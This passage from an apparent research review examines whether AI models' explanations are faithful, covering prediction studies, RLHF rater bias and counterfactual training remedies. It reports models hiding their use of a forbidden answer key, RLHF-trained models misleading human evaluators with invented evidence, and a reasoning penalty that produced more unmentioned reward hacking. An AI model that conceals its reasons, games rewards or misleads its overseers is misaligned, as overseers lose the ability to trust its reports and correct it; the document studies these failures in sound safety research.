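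| Study | Who predicted | Control without explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | 32 people | Yes | Significant gain in 2 of 20 comparisons |
| Chen and colleagues, factual questions | People | No | 80% right with explanations |
| Chen and colleagues, choice of reply | GPT-4 | No | 89% right with explanations |
| Hong and Roth | 28 people | Yes | 61% right without, 63% with |
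| Hong and Roth | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 | Yes | Gains of about 31 and 15 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five models | Yes | Gains of 4 to 11 points |

Some explanations fail badly in ways the averages don't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors, after reading it, wrongly predict the model's answer to the changed question. This happened about 7% of the time for leading models, and 15% and 13% of the time for two very small ones. The definition does not require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may be like the 17 loan predictions that were wrong both times. The share of cases in which the explanation caused the errors could therefore be lower.

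In one of the researchers' examples, the model's explanation is clearly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, saying it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A rater who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle.

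Moral dilemmas like this one had the lowest average normalised gain, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For one of Google's Gemma models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −30%.

### What the reader already knows

A reader who knows the subject can ignore the explanation, work out the correct answer and predict that the model will give it. If the model is right 90% of the time, this reader will score 90% without learning anything about how it works. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested people on a model that identifies birds, therefore scores participants separately on naming the right bird and on predicting the model's choice, including its mistakes.

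Hase and Bansal made sure that the model was wrong on half of the items. On a question with two possible answers, a rater who always gives the true answer therefore predicts the model correctly only 50% of the time. To do better, the rater has to anticipate the model's errors.

This works less well if the reader tends to make the same errors as the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, again with half of the items misclassified. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 70% without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. A score that high requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

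Adding explanations changed the predictors' answers little, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. The predictors averaged 71% with either method. They were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. People may also share fewer mistakes with a classifier than another model does, but the experiment did not test this.

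Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" stops predictors from simply solving the task. But Poché and colleagues found that, with these labels, the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed which category each label stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

The control condition is the most direct reply to the objection, because readers have the same prior knowledge with and without the explanation. Subtracting the score without the explanation from the score with it removes what that knowledge contributes by itself. The remaining gain may still not come from the model's account of its own reasons, since an explanation might help by reminding the reader of a relevant fact or correcting a bad habit. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, when the answer had not changed, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations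 and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A warning not to expect too many changes might have had some of the same effect.

Mayne and colleagues tested a better control by replacing each explanation with one written for the same answer by a model from a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example). The other model had no access to the first model's reasoning, but its explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the normalised gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from content that another capable model could write in support of the answer.

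They attribute the remaining 2 to 4 points to "privileged access", meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. But a model may weigh evidence in much the same way whenever it sees a question, so its explanation could reveal its usual preferences without reporting how it reached that particular answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of privileged access in a different test. They trained two small models to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did.

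### Predicting an answer without describing its cause

An explanation can also support good predictions while giving the wrong cause. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce people's answers to multiplication problems, but most people do not multiply that way.

The pneumonia model in the clinicians' trial shows how this could happen with an explanation. Its planted flaw made it diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation "The model diagnoses pneumonia in frail patients" would be false, but someone using it would predict many of the model's answers correctly because people over 80 are often frail. Changing the patient to a frail 50-year-old would expose the error. The prediction score therefore depends on whether the researchers choose cases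 where the stated reason and the real one lead to different predictions.

Choosing cases for readers to predict is difficult. A small change to the original case may leave out the combination of factors that matters, and an artificial change may produce a patient who could not exist. A case far from the original tests knowledge that the explanation does not provide. Mayne and colleagues give an example in which a model compares weights to decide that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader may fully understand the model's method and still not know what weight the model will assign to a dollar bill.

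The choice of questions can greatly change the results. In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how the researchers changed the questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a training method that, according to Karvonen and colleagues, improved results by 35 points in tests with planted hints but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

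Karvonen and colleagues instead look for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number, saying it returned values from 2 to 9 when the real range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1. "The names misled the model" is therefore a well-tested explanation of when the error occurs, but it does not describe the computation that turns the names into a wrong answer. Karvonen and colleagues say they use "explanation" only for claims about behaviour.

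A faithful explanation can also get a low prediction score because it is hard to use. Chen and colleagues point out that a full list of a model's internal weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a person trying to predict its answers. In a less extreme case, Mayne and colleagues gave predictors either the chains of thought of Alibaba's Qwen models or the explanations those models wrote for users, and the explanations led to better predictions. A chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces the answer, but these chains were more than five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

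### When to ask for a prediction

Asking raters to predict what the model will do gives researchers a result that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. If Hong and Roth had asked only about confidence, they would have concluded that explanations helped people a great deal. Researchers who collect ratings of faithfulness could, with little extra work, add a few changed questions, a control group that sees no explanations, and enough cases in which the model is wrong. They could then check whether the explanations that raters score highly are the ones that improve raters' predictions. Hase and Bansal came close to doing this in 2020.

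A prediction score is less useful for judging a single explanation. A reader who correctly predicts the model's answers to five of six changed questions may have been lucky, or might have got the same five right without the explanation. Anyone who can run the changed questions on the model also doesn't need to predict its answers, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. The score is mainly useful for deciding how far to trust a model's explanations in situations where nobody can run the test, and only if those situations resemble the ones tested.

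Predicting what a model will do also cannot replace judging whether its reasons are good. If a bank's model rejected applicants because of their postcode and its explanations included that reason, readers could predict its decisions almost perfectly. It would still take a rater with the right expertise to judge whether a postcode is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

The largest gains so far come from models predicting other models. People gained about 2 points in Hong and Roth's study, but they read explanations from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Explanations from current models might help people more, or might only make them more confident. Repeating Mayne and colleagues' study with human predictors, including the comparison with another model's explanations, would help settle this.

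## Using human ratings to train models

Developers also use people's judgments of explanations to train models. An error that raters share can then change the explanations a model writes for all its users.

### From ratings to a reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. People first compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which gives developers a preference pair. The developers then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, r. They adjust the reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices, usually with this formula:

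P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores should split the raters evenly, and a one-point lead means about 73% prefer the higher-scoring response. In the last stage, the model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces people here because training needs far more scores than people could give.

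Two simpler methods also use reward models or preference pairs. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. The model itself doesn't change. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on preference pairs. It doesn't use a reward model during training, although developers often use one to produce the pairs.

In all of these methods, the rater and the reward model evaluate explanations from text alone, so an explanation that leaves out a professor's hint may well score higher than one that mentions it.

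### Random error and shared bias

Suppose raters give a faithful explanation a mean score of 1.0 and a more plausible but unfaithful one a mean of 1.6, and individual scores vary randomly around those means with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between one rater's two scores then has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. If the variation is normally distributed, one rater will prefer the unfaithful explanation 58% of the time.

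Two such raters would make the same choice only about 51% of the time, so their choices would look almost entirely random in an agreement study. Averaging scores from more raters removes most of the random error but leaves their shared 0.6-point bias towards the unfaithful explanation. With 100 raters, the standard deviation of the difference between the average scores falls to 0.28, and the unfaithful explanation gets the higher average 98% of the time. If the raters had shared a 0.6-point bias towards the faithful explanation instead, the average would have been right 98% of the time.

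Few developers could afford 100 raters for every pair, but a reward model learns from many pairs at once, which has a similar effect. In 1,000 comparisons of this kind, each by a different rater, about 584 would favour the unfaithful explanation. If raters had no real preference, the count would rarely exceed 535. If the unfaithful explanations share a recognisable style, the reward model can learn to score them higher. By the formula above, a 58% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.34.

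The last stage of training can greatly increase that small lead. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a setting called β controls how strongly. In the standard version, training that fully optimises its objective multiplies the odds of an unfaithful explanation by e^(0.34/β). If the model originally wrote faithful and unfaithful explanations equally often, a β of 1 makes 58% of them unfaithful, which matches the raters' preference, while a β of 0.1 makes 97% unfaithful.

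Real explanations differ in many ways at once, so the bias will rarely be this simple. Known-truth items could help a developer estimate the bias, but training may lead the model to write explanations unlike any of those items.

One group of raters can also have a bias that another lacks. For example, in *Faithful or Just Plausible*, a reward model trained on the physicians' completeness scores would favour ChatGPT's style, while one trained on the lay raters' scores for ease of understanding would favour Gemini's. The two groups used different scales, so the contrast partly reflects what the researchers asked them. But the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study also differed widely, even though they used the same rubric.

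Suppose half of the potential raters prefer the unfaithful explanation by 0.6 points and the other half prefer the faithful one by the same margin. A large panel drawn equally from both halves would favour neither explanation. A panel of 100 drawn from only one half would be wrong 98% of the time or right 98% of the time, depending on which half the developer happened to recruit. The raters would agree with each other equally often in both cases, so the developer could not use their agreement to tell whether the panel was right.

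### Rewarding the concealed use of an answer key

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether a judge that sees only text encourages a model to hide its reasons. They used a reward model in place of human raters throughout.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt included a "math book" with two worked solutions, one of them for the problem the model had to answer, and told the model not to use either. The researchers measured how much the model relied on the matching solution by replacing it with one for an unrelated problem and asking again.

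The reward model gave correct responses higher scores than incorrect ones. Among correct responses, it gave lower scores to those in which the model disclosed using the answer key. A model could therefore get the highest scores by using the answer key without mentioning it.

When the reward model chose the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The rise in accuracy does not by itself indicate more cheating, because a reward model that can recognise good mathematics will also pick better responses when the book lacks the solution. The published gaps imply that accuracy in that condition rose from about 56% to 79%. The advantage of having the solution shrank from 18.8 percentage points to 15.0, perhaps because accuracy had little room to rise above 93.6%. The fall in admissions amounts to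 only two or three responses in a test set of 254. The experiment does show that selection by reward failed to expose the cheating, since having the solution still raised accuracy by 15 points and fewer than 2% of the chosen responses mentioned it.

A second task gives stronger evidence. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun to fill the gap in sentences such as one about a client who heard a good review of a toolmaker's service. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. When the researchers replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person", the implied share rose only from about 49% to 52%. Selection therefore increased the model's reliance on the profession by about 13 points, while admissions of using stereotypes rose by only 7, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

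### Adding what the text leaves out

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model evidence from a counterfactual test. They rerun each prompt without the forbidden solution or the profession. If the answer changes, they append a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the original response before the reward model scores it. They don't change the reward model, which already gives admissions lower scores, so concealment no longer earns a higher score.

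They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The broad rule adds it whenever the answer changes. The narrow rule adds it only when the original answer was the one the cue pointed to (the correct option or the stereotyped pronoun) and the new answer was not. With best-of-16 selection, the narrow rule removed 41% of the advantage the model gained from the solution and 71% of the effect of the profession, compared with 9% and 32% for the broad rule.

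The researchers also trained models with DPO on pairs chosen by two reward models. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present and the explanation didn't mention the cue. The table shows the share of test items with unfaithful explanations, based on the majority of 16 responses.

| | Algebra, larger reward model | Algebra, smaller reward model | Pronouns, larger reward model | Pronouns, smaller reward model |
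|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before DPO** | 27.2% | 27.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| **Ordinary DPO** | 33.9% | 34.0% | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| **DPO, broad rule** | 35.2% | 33.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| **DPO, narrow rule** | 32.5% | 31.6% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

Ordinary DPO made explanations less faithful in three of the four cases, but with the smaller reward model it made them more faithful on the pronoun task. The harm therefore depends on which explanations a particular reward model scores highly. The remedy worked well on the pronoun task but hardly at all on algebra.

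Random changes in the model's answers may explain part of the difference. A model that solves only about 56% of the problems without the solution will often give a different answer on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the book. Each such change can trigger a false confession, which adds noise to the signal. The narrow rule avoids some of these, but applying it requires the correct answer.

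The remedy also discourages using a cue more than it encourages honesty about using it. A response that admits using the answer key gets the same added sentence as one that hides it, so the surest way for a model to score well is to solve the problem without the key. Even so, admissions usually became more common. In practice, developers also have to know which cue to remove, and Ferreira and colleagues tested only two cues.

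People rating the same responses couldn't see whether the model had used the book either. They might penalize a response for admitting it less than the reward model did, in which case concealing it would raise the model's reward by less. Nobody in this experiment measured that, though researchers could easily do so by showing raters the same responses with and without the counterfactual result.

### Training that misled human evaluators

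*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same kind of training can produce outputs that mislead people as well as reward models. The experiment used small models that are now long out of date. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

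The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from users of a chatbot comparison site. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering or computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
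|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in outputs people approved** | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| **People's error rate before training** | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| **People's error rate after training** | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

After training, the outputs were correct only slightly more often. People approved more outputs because they accepted more wrong ones. For the questions with the specific reward, they approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate was 58.5%, worse than a coin toss. The trained models learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

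The programming task shows why a reward that closely matches human judgment offers little protection. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. They observed that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). By the standard many studies apply to model judges, it was an excellent substitute for a person. But actual correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49, and training on the reward produced programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors and were harder to read.

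The evaluators judged whether outputs were correct, not whether explanations were faithful. They also had very little time. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. More time would probably have reduced their errors, but the time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot by itself explain why errors increased.

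Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had identified planted misbehaviour in another model almost perfectly. It did no better than chance on the models they had trained, which adds to the doubt that success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

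The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of its hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

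If hacks increased in proportion to those features, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Someone counting references to hacking in the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, references to hacking stayed about as common throughout, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

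No human rater was involved, but raters could unintentionally apply the same pressure. If they give low scores to reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a model can improve its scores by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Raters would give a low score whether they considered the shortcut a bad reason or the explanation unfaithful, and the training algorithm receives only that score.

The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has had similar accidents. It warns that developers might believe bad behaviour was unintentional because the model's written reasoning was misleading. It also warns that developers sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could then inherit the habit. The post notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on written reasoning, which limits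 how far these accidents undermine the report.

### Highly rated reasoning as training data

Developers can also use ratings to choose examples for a model to imitate. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared reasoning that people found easy to follow with reasoning that helped other models learn. The questions were about events that overlap in time, and the model had to find the relevant facts in a passage.

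The researchers trained four small models on correct answers paired with one of four kinds of reasoning. The first kind was DeepSeek R1's original chain of thought. Another model turned these chains into the second and third kinds, short summaries and explanations written afterwards. A program produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts, so the researchers knew that the steps were correct. Separately, they asked 100 people to rate the reasoning from 1 to 5, with 25 people seeing each kind.

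People liked R1's original chains least. They rated them 3.46 for being easy to follow at each step, compared with 4.28 to 4.84 for the other kinds, and found them far more frustrating to read. But three of the four small models performed best when trained on those chains. Models trained on the program's reasoning were among the least accurate, although people gave that reasoning some of the highest ratings. Choosing training data by these ratings would have excluded the most useful kind for most of these models.

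Bhambri and colleagues asked raters whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it was consistent with the facts in the passage, and they call both questions measures of faithfulness. A person can answer both without knowing why the model gave its answer, so R1's low scores (3.33 and 3.34) do not mean that its chains were unfaithful. The scores were low because the chains were long and hard to read. Their length might also explain why they were useful for training the small models, since the summaries had to be under 100 words and gave those models less to learn from.

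The experiment therefore shows a conflict between readability and accuracy. It doesn't show whether training a model on highly rated reasoning would teach it to explain itself faithfully. To find out, researchers would have to run counterfactual tests on the trained models as well as check their answers.

### Training without asking people what is faithful

A developer can avoid the raters' bias by rewarding explanations that match something measured. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with decisions whose basis they knew, because they had trained the models to give particular weights to different attributes. For example, a model choosing between flats might give natural light twice as much weight as distance from the station. The researchers asked the models to report these weights and compared the reports with the true values.

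The models could report their weights with some accuracy, and further training made the reports more accurate. The improvement carried over to other complex decisions, including ones for which the researchers had not trained any preferences into the models. A report, such as that light matters twice as much as distance, was scored on how close it came to the real weights, so a rater's sense of a good reason had no influence on the score.

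A list of weights is much simpler than a chain of thought, and few real decisions come with known weights to check a report against. The weights also summarise how the model chooses, so a correct report may predict its choices well without describing the computation behind them. Still, this is some of the best evidence that training can make models' accounts of themselves more accurate and not just more convincing.

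Foutter and colleagues rewarded consistency, which people can check. They first studied the effect of training a driving model only on the path it plans. An annotator compared one such model's written reasoning before and after this training in 200 scenes. The planned path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

They then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to estimate whether each part of the model's reasoning was consistent with the part before it, from the camera image to the planned path. The critic also checked whether the planned path matched the model's stated justification. They used the critic's estimates as a reward as they continued training the driving model.

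The resulting model scored 4% higher on faithfulness than one trained to match its actions to its reasoning, and 18% higher than one trained on the planned path alone. It drove about as well as both. Since the researchers define faithfulness here as consistency, these gains mean only that the written steps were more consistent with each other.

The researchers also ran a test that is harder to pass with consistent writing alone. They edited road scenes to create rare situations, such as a fallen tree blocking the lane, and checked whether the model's stated reasons and actions changed accordingly. The model trained with the critic was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading alternative. This is good evidence that its outputs depended more on what was in the scene, though the tree could still have affected the action without affecting it through the written reasoning. Training rewarded consistency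 using the critic's scores, so it could not discourage inconsistencies that the critic missed.

Another option is to train directly on counterfactual tests. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a framework called FaithMATE to find out whether training on one test improves results on others. They collected no human ratings, for the same reasons as Jacovi and Goldberg.

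For each question, a model wrote several chains of thought, and the researchers scored them all with one of five tests. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Four of the tests alter the chain by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols or paraphrasing its opening. A model that depends on its chain should become less sure of its answer after any of the first three changes, but a paraphrase should make no difference. The fifth test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and checks whether its answer changes.

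The gains carried over only some of the time. Training on one of the four chain-altering tests improved results on another in 45 of 72 cases for science questions and 51 of 72 for logic questions, where chance would give about 36. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase results worse in 8 of 12 cases. Gains from training on the unlearning test carried over more often. Results improved in 47 of 55 cases across the chain-altering tests and a test that compares which input words mattered to the chain and to the answer. Most of the gains were small, often a few hundredths of a point on scales with a maximum of 1.

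Some of the improvements would have been obvious to a human rater. Before training, one model chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health but wrote that the main benefit of a spa was often cosmetic. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which is good for health according to the question. But some of the largest gains on the unlearning test came with little visible change in the text, so a person would probably have rated those chains of reasoning the same before and after training.

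A model can also improve on these tests by depending more on what it writes, whereas Plunkett and colleagues' models learned to describe themselves more accurately. It could score well on three of the chain-altering tests just by becoming more sensitive to changes in its chain. When Sun and colleagues combined the changes from two training runs in one Llama model, its score on the test that cuts the chain short rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but its paraphrase score, which should be zero, went from −0.022 to −0.040. Developers who train on tests that reward sensitivity should therefore keep at least one test that rewards stability, such as paraphrasing, for the final evaluation.
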